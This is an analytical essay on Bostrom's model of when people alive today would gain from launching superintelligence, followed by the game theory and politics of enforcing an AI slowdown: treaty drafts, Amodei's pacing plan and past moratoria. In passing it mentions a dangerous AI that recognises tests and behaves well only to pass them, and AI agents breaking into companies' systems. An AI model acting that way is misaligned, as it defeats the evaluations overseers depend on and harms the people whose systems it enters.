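Bostrom's model shows that life expectancy would rise even at a 97 percent risk, but he does not conclude that this risk is acceptable, and has warned that reading the model that way would be highly misleading. The model does not account for how the gains and losses are distributed, and it gives the thousandth extra year of life the same value as the first.

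To show how much the distribution matters, one reader imagined an offer to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years, yet almost anyone would find the offer monstrous. The offer is even better than the gamble for humanity's survival, since the remaining 3 percent could rebuild. Bostrom answered that actively killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the offer would leave people with very unequal lives. Both points are fair, but they appeal to values that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out, so they are also reasons not to rely on that calculation alone.

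### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. As in the impersonal model, the launch risk p falls from p₀ at a proportional rate k. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful one. If the launch takes place after T years, the average person can expect to live another

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p)/m₁

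years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive by then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times her life expectancy after a success, 1/m₁. Differentiating gives

dE/dT = (e^(−m₀T)/m₁) × [kp − m₀(1 − p) + m₁].

As before, kp is the gain from safety work. The cost of waiting is now m₀(1 − p), the rate at which people die who would have benefited from a successful launch. The small term m₁ allows for the time that people spend alive while they wait. The bracket is zero when

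p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

The risk falls to this level after (1/k) × ln(p₀/p) years.

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best time to launch depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, it is best to launch once it reaches a threshold of 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent, which takes about 9 years. At 50 percent a year, the threshold is about 5 percent, reached after about 5 years. At 1 percent a year, the threshold is 69 percent. The initial risk is already below that, so launching immediately is best, despite the 50 percent risk.

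In the 10 percent case, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and a launch after nine years gives about 900. Waiting 39 years is best for humanity's survival but gives only about 545. By this measure, people alive today would do better with an immediate launch at even odds of extinction than with the 39-year wait.

The same rule appears in the paper's appendix, except that Bostrom states progress as the fraction of risk removed each year. Removing 50 percent a year means k = −ln(0.5), or 0.69, so he gets a launch after 3.9 years at a risk of 3.4 percent. Some of his other results are:

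| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For an initial risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress, the paper also prints 14.3 years. Its own formula gives about 31, so this is probably a misprint.)

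Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, so a short wait is enough. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The second result is more troubling. An immediate launch can be best even at a risk of 95 percent, if safety research achieves nothing. The model assigns no value to leaving the world to later generations, so once waiting no longer helps people alive today, they have no reason to delay.

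### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how each one changes the best length of time to wait when the initial risk is 50 percent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
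| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. This change is much bigger than it appears from the middle column, and it is why the best wait when progress is slow rises from nothing to 29 years.

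If life will be better after the launch, there is more reason to launch soon, since people miss out on that better life while they wait. This can reverse the effect of discounting. With 10 percent progress and life equally good before and after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is twice as good after the launch, the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because people who discount the future more heavily want the better life sooner.

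But even a wonderful future can justify only so much haste. As the quality of life after a launch grows without bound, the risk threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), where ρ is the discount rate. With ρ at 3 percent and k at 10 percent, that is about 35 percent. People should therefore not launch at a 50 percent risk, even for an infinitely good future, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

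To model risk aversion, Bostrom makes the value of a life of discounted length x proportional to x^(1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling x then multiplies the life's value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, instead of 2. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling her discounted lifespan and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the risk of death were slightly below 40 percent. Many people would surely refuse that too, so "moderate" may overstate how risk-averse these preferences are. With this setting, an initial risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress, launching at the best time carries a 20.6 percent risk of killing everyone.

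### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, Bostrom has assumed that people could launch AGI today and that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. He next adds a wait before AGI exists and the burst of safety progress after it arrives. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately, and safety work lowers the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. The three complications from the last table still apply.

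If the initial risk is 1 percent, the best choice is to launch at once. The best wait is 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. Each wait ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the recommended pauses largely reflect guesses about how long each burst of progress will last. The pauses also do not make the launch very safe, since an initial risk of 50 percent falls only to about 26 percent after 1.3 years.

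If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying is often best because it brings forward the burst of safety progress that comes once AGI exists. In another scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year until then. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

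Bostrom therefore summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then be ready to stop briefly before launching it at scale. This advice assumes that developers can stop at the right moment and that hurrying adds no danger beyond the loss of some early research time. If rushed developers also build systems that are harder to make safe, the calculation understates the danger of hurrying. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

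A fixed pause also can't be adjusted for what people learn during it. In another model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

The first test comes when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. So a single pass is informative but far from enough.

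Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the rest. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.05 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a variant with faster progress later, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.23 years and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing is worthwhile in both because people launch sooner in the cases that look safe.

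These gains are small partly because the tests in Bostrom's model are infrequent and crude. But they may also be harder to cheat than real tests, because a dangerous system in the model cannot recognise a test and behave well just to pass it.

### Riches and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies how this tolerance for risk depends on longer life and on the wealth that AI might create. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers mortality, the planner should tolerate a much greater total risk.

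A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Let the AI raise consumption by 10 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and let a year of life now be worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. The left side is what another year of growth adds, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction.

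The answer depends on risk aversion, γ, which now applies to consumption instead of length of life. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Best running time | Total risk of extinction | Most risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | Any risk below 100% |
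| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 8% |

People who value extra money less as they get richer would stop AI development early, because no amount of consumption can make a year of life much better than it already is. But if AI doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, and people valued those years equally, they would gain from accepting any risk below 50 percent. This would hold however quickly extra money lost its value to them, because both the gain and the possible loss would be in years of life. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances that extend life, and someone who expected AI to make people rich but not long-lived should be far more cautious.

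### What living people want

Haggstrom agrees that an aligned superintelligence would have excellent prospects of radically extending life. But he objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, and largely ignores what they want. If asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he expects the average person would not say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question was mad. He argues that it would be paternalistic to tell people they are confused about their own preferences and then launch a superintelligence for their benefit.

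That is a plausible guess about what a survey would find. People do not always know what they would want in unfamiliar circumstances, and a healthy forty-year-old may answer differently once she has cancer. But if most people would refuse a risk of this size after careful thought, it is hard to argue that taking it is in their interests.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he does not require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. When a reader of the paper made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a surgical patient makes the final decision herself, but somebody can still analyse the trade-offs to help her choose. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should make the final decision when everyone bears the risk.

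The same reader wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves out both. On the point about children, Bostrom replies that concerns for family roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man who has time to wait may want an earlier one for his parents.

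This works for living relatives but not for the grandchildren people hope to have, because people not yet born cannot be on the other side of the balance. Bostrom accepts that people also want the world not to end, but he assigns that wish to the impersonal analysis he postponed. Yet it is a preference of existing people, and a failed launch would frustrate it.

Another commenter doubted that this preference is strong, citing falling birth rates, the weak response to climate change, and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. These examples are hard to compare, since people who have few children may still care whether anyone has any. But they do suggest that most people care somewhat about humanity's future,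 though less about each possible future person than about themselves.

Haggstrom is angry partly because of how others might use the paper. He thinks the restriction to existing people allows Bostrom to disown the paper's reckless implications, and that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He has some basis for this worry, because Bostrom presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without repeating that it depends on whose interests count. But Bostrom did put "Existing People" in the paper's subtitle, and his earlier papers worked out the impersonal view in detail. It would also be odd if philosophers could study only the theories they already accepted.

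### How much depends on the medicine

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which some readers thought arbitrary, has little effect on the threshold. If a successful launch abolished death altogether, the threshold at 10 percent progress would rise only from 19.4 to 20 percent. If treatments took ten years to arrive after the launch, it would be about 19.3 percent. Assuming a much smaller medical gain has a larger effect. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the best wait from a 50 percent risk would be 20 years instead of 9.

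An average life expectancy also doesn't show who gets the treatment. An average of 1,400 years could mean that everyone lives that long, or that half the population lives twice as long and the other half dies immediately. Bostrom mostly leaves aside how AI's benefits would be shared, though he does consider how the best date differs between groups such as the old and the young.

Some people may not want to live so long. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. If this were right, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young would have much to lose and everyone would have less to gain. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people find long life unattractive mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than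 two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Many very old people therefore value their time highly even in poor health, though this is not evidence about what a person would want at 500.

The simple model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. Some readers worried about a worse outcome, in which AI, or whoever controls it, keeps people alive in misery. If failure led to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment.

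The most practical objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. If doctors could slow ageing without it, existing people would lose far less by waiting. Suppose ordinary medicine raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 200 years. If the initial risk were 50 percent and safety research cut the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait would rise from 9 to 25 years, and the risk worth accepting would fall from 19 to about 4 percent.

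Bostrom argues that a longer wait can make sense if people are less likely to die during it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching, because the risk of dying during that time would be lower than the present risk over ten years. He also considers a case where mortality falls to the post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes available. If AGI is available immediately and the initial risk is 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate. At a 1.5 percent rate, the best pause is 14.9 years.

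One critic complained that these are side calculations. Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so his main tables in effect treat it as impossible. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but notes that it has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. That reply is sensible, but it also weakens the surgery comparison, because a patient who might soon get an effective drug has a better reason to put off the operation.

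### The assumption that separates the two answers

The person-affecting and impersonal rules have almost the same form. The impersonal threshold is r/(r + k), where r is the background risk to humanity. The person-affecting threshold is close to m₀/(m₀ + k), because m₁ is tiny. The rules differ in whether they measure the harm of waiting by the rate at which humanity might be destroyed or by the rate at which individuals die.

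With r at 0.1 percent and m₀ at 2.5 percent, an individual's yearly risk of death is 25 times humanity's. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, the two rules give:

| Rate of safety progress | Best for people alive now | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Now, at 50% risk | 170 years, at 9% |
| 10% a year | 9 years, at 19% | 39 years, at 1% |
| 50% a year | 5 years, at 5% | 11 years, at 0.2% |

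Both columns are based on the same danger from AI and the same progress in safety research. People who agree on every fact about the technology could still disagree about the date by decades, depending on whether they think a death matters less when somebody else is born. If safety research is fast, they would disagree by only a few years.

Few people hold a pure form of either view, and at 10 percent progress a compromise requires surprisingly little sacrifice. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The launch could then wait about 20 years instead of 9, and the launch risk would fall from 19 to 7 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving would be about 91 percent, compared with 80 percent at the date best for existing people and 95 percent at the date best for humanity.

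At 1 percent progress, no compromise keeps the losses so small. A 20-year wait would use up about a quarter of existing people's life expectancy and still leave a 41 percent risk at launch, while the 170-year wait would outlast everyone now alive.

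## Whether a delay could be enforced, and what it might cause

A wait of nine years, or 39, helps only if every developer that could launch advanced AI waits. In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies said they wanted to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Axios reported his statement within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right".

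In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, try to explain why the AI race went on anyway. They describe a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win, so the race between countries gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other.

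### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two developers can each wait or race. If both wait, each gets 3. Finishing first without a catastrophe is worth 5, and any other outcome of a race is worth 0. A developer that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each has an even chance of doing so. Let x be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − x), racing against a rival who also races is worth 2.5(1 − x), and waiting while the rival races is worth 0.

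With x at 20 percent, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and each get 2, although each could have had 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

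With x at 60 percent, the same formulas give a different game:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to wait if its rival waits. This is a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will.

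If A thinks B will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so waiting is better when q is above one half. Two developers who both want to wait may therefore race only because each doubts the other. Inspections that raise their confidence above one half would solve the problem, and neither would then have a reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A would race even if it were sure that B was waiting. Getting A to wait would require changing the payoffs, for example with a penalty larger than the extra 1 that A gets by racing alone.

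Landemore and Tang think that both AI races are stag hunts, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin the leader too. If so, a slowdown needs a way to check what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe, but not a global authority that forces everyone to comply. Evaluators hired by the companies to apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness.

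Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published two months before their essay, calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because whoever slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. But that risk exists in both games, since waiting alone scores 0 in each table. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a player would do if it were sure that its rival would wait.

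President Trump's public comments make the AI race sound like a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". A player who believes that has strong reason to keep racing even if the rival stops. But according to Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, Trump also said in May that he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Two countries can want a hotline and still want to win, so this is only weak evidence of stag-hunt preferences.

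Which game the players are in depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. In the example, a lone racer does worse than two developers who wait together only if x is above 40 percent, and Amodei's own estimate of disaster is lower, at 10 to 25 percent. But the example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing, which is implausible if the catastrophe is extinction. If a catastrophe counts as −20 for everyone, the threshold falls to 8 percent. Two governments could agree on the odds and still be playing different games if one of them thinks that losing to the other would be nearly as bad as extinction. Even in a stag hunt, waiting can require a lot of trust. With a catastrophe at −20 and a 10 percent risk, each side should wait only if it is more than about 82 percent sure that the other will.

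Cooperation can also hold in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly and can see each other cheat. In the first table, a side that cheats gains 1 in the round when it breaks the deal, then loses 1 in every round once the other side starts racing again. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the race has at least two more rounds to run. It might bring one if a single burst of AI self-improvement could settle the race before anyone reacted. So in both games a lot depends on how fast each side can detect cheating, which is the problem the most detailed plans try to solve.

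### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted the example treaty for a conditional prohibition. They want the United States and China to join from the start. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, the next-closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

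Their agreement, published in November 2025, would work like this:

1. The two governments form an executive council, which other powerful states may join later. They keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.
2. The council limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Nobody may use more than 10^24 to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
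3. Intelligence agencies and police locate the world's existing AI chips with the help of sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They also track new chips from the factory onwards. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
4. Inspectors at the monitored sites check whether the chips are running existing models, which stays legal, or training new ones. They need physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the work.
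5. Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or the monitoring less reliable. They check by interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the skills to do such research, which makes this easier.
6. Members use export controls and sanctions against states that stay outside or cheat. If these fail, they may go further to disrupt a project.

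The limits on chips and on training fit together fairly well. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, though developers typically get perhaps half that. Sixteen of them would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a medium-sized run without permission, but a forbidden run would take too long to be useful. The upper limit is also strict by present standards. Developers used about four times as much computation to train DeepSeek-R1 and about five times as much to train gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025.

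The drafters seem least happy with the ban on research. They include it because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a run of about 10^22 operations would do what took 10^24 at the start. After eight years, a good home computer could do it in a few weeks, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers or should want to. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

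Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. Because existing chips would survive, a country that withdrew could quickly resume training. Destroying the chips and the factories would delay a restart by a decade or more, but the losses would be much greater. They also acknowledge that no government is yet willing to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

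The plan's drafters thought in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Part of that judgement may already be out of date. The plan controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models. If an existing model can do much of AI research, a government that wants to stop progress also has to control what people ask the model to do. According to Amodei, AI's growing ability to build its successors has been the main reason for faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. A treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls that the drafters hoped to avoid.

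### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan starts instead with individual companies. Each frontier developer first gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them.

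In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may grow. They need government help because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the third step, the democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he doesn't want training to stop.

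The first step could provide some of the checking that a stag hunt requires, at least between companies. The second is limited by the American lead over China, which Amodei himself says is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the democracies slowed on their own for longer than that, they would fall behind, unless export controls on chips widened their lead. A year is near the lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

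Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial advantage in computing power, which is why Amodei puts China last. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance can't be limited to one alliance. The paper proposes starting a verification process in the UN General Assembly before the next major leap in capability. The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members but generally cannot bind them, so it is hard to imagine it setting a speed limit within a year.

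Amodei took the name of his plan from *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' July appeal to Washington. A copy of the list made on 28 July, the day they published the appeal, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result.

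The signatories argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself instead of asking the government to stop it, a complaint listed in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In both tables above, a developer that waits alone gets nothing, which supports the signatories' argument. But the tables include only waiting and racing, while a real company can also slow down a little and see whether anyone follows.

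In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also started moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

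A six-week delay is a significant setback among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning of trading proves little, but it counts against the idea that any unilateral delay would ruin a company.

The 14-day wait impressed people less. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, so his own company is starting at less than a quarter of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would go through six more generations before it became extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days,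 and even six 90-day waits would add up to only about a year and a half.

Amodei's legal proposals go further than the voluntary steps. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and a developer whose safety measures had not kept up with its model's abilities would have to stop until they did. No such law exists, and the nearest thing in Washington is a one-page accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums it up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

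### What earlier halts achieved

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous or contested work before, with mixed results:

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | All test explosions by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 to 1961 | Until the Soviet Union resumed |
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | Yes |
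| Commercial whaling | Hunting of large whales for profit | Since 1986 | Mostly, with a few countries opting out |
| Gain-of-function research | US federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Yes, within its narrow scope |

People who think researchers can restrain themselves usually cite the recombinant DNA moratorium. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules graded by risk, though they still barred the most dangerous experiments. One idea that helped was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside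 the laboratory.

The biologists stopped for about seven months, found a usable safeguard and started again. AI developers would find each of those steps harder. Berg was addressing a small field funded mostly by public grants, where a scientist who waited might lose a discovery but not a large sum of money. By contrast, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to a July 2026 Axios report. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the weakened bacteria for superintelligence, so a halt that depended on finding one could last much longer than seven months.

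A government can pause research that it funds, as the United States did with gain-of-function studies. Officials stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. Three years later, the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review of such proposals. The pause never applied to other countries or to privately funded research. A similar funding freeze would barely affect the leading AI companies, because they don't depend on research grants.

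The nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel to the race between Washington and Beijing, but it ended less encouragingly. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, with no agreed inspections. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. It had evidently prepared during the halt, because it carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest human-made explosion in history. Two years later, the same three powers signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect.

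Verification would be harder for AI than for most of those tests. Instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but from outside a data centre, a forbidden training run looks like ordinary work, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors next to the chips. Frontier AI also needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, which makes it easier to control than gene splicing.

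### How a delay could backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause at the right moment, but he has listed ways in which a pause could do more harm than good even if governments managed to enforce it. Critics of the various plans have raised other possible harms.

A halt might come too early for researchers to learn much from it, and if nothing terrible happens, the public may refuse to support a second halt later, when it would do the most good. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. A halt also gets harder to enforce with time, because chips spread and better algorithms make the cluster that inspectors have to find three times smaller each year. The objection that a halt would come too early is less convincing than it was in 2023, since AI agents broke into outside companies'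 systems in 2026.

A halt might also move the work to less careful people, because if only cautious companies stop, advanced AI will come from the others. The best solution is for every developer to stop, or for the cautious ones to pause no longer than their lead. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for four is still ahead when it resumes. This second option allows only short pauses, and it assumes that the lead is real and that rivals can't steal the model.

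Governments might be the less careful developers. If they exempted military work from a ban, the best researchers and the most powerful chips would gradually move into secret projects that no outside evaluator can enter. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. The convention had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues would apply their rules to states as well as companies, and they think that large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist yet. If they are right, inspection would be easier now than after the first such facility opens.

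A delay could also make AI progress more sudden by creating a surplus of computing power, often called an overhang. If large training runs were banned for five years, the world's stock of AI chips might double every year while algorithms became three times as efficient every year. When the ban ended, developers would have 2^5 = 32 times as many chips, and each chip would do the work of 3^5 = 243. They could increase the effective computing power used for training almost 8,000-fold in a single step, with no intermediate models to learn from.

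The size of that leap depends on what the ban covers. If governments also stop research on algorithms, the factor of 243 largely disappears, and chipmakers would presumably build fewer chips if nobody could use them for training. Governments can also raise the limit gradually. If it doubled every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use up a 32-fold surplus. But nobody will be there to enforce a gradual increase if the ban collapses because a major power walks out, as the test moratorium did in 1961.

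Agencies that enforce a delay by tracking chips, watching data centres and questioning researchers could use the same powers for other purposes, and such powers tend to last. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence to be obedient, but a weaker one to someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology, because on that view the surveillance is a pure loss. Narrow powers would help in either case. A rule about clusters worth half a million dollars hardly affects private life, but a rule about home computers would, so the ban on research also protects people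 from having to accept a rule about home computers.

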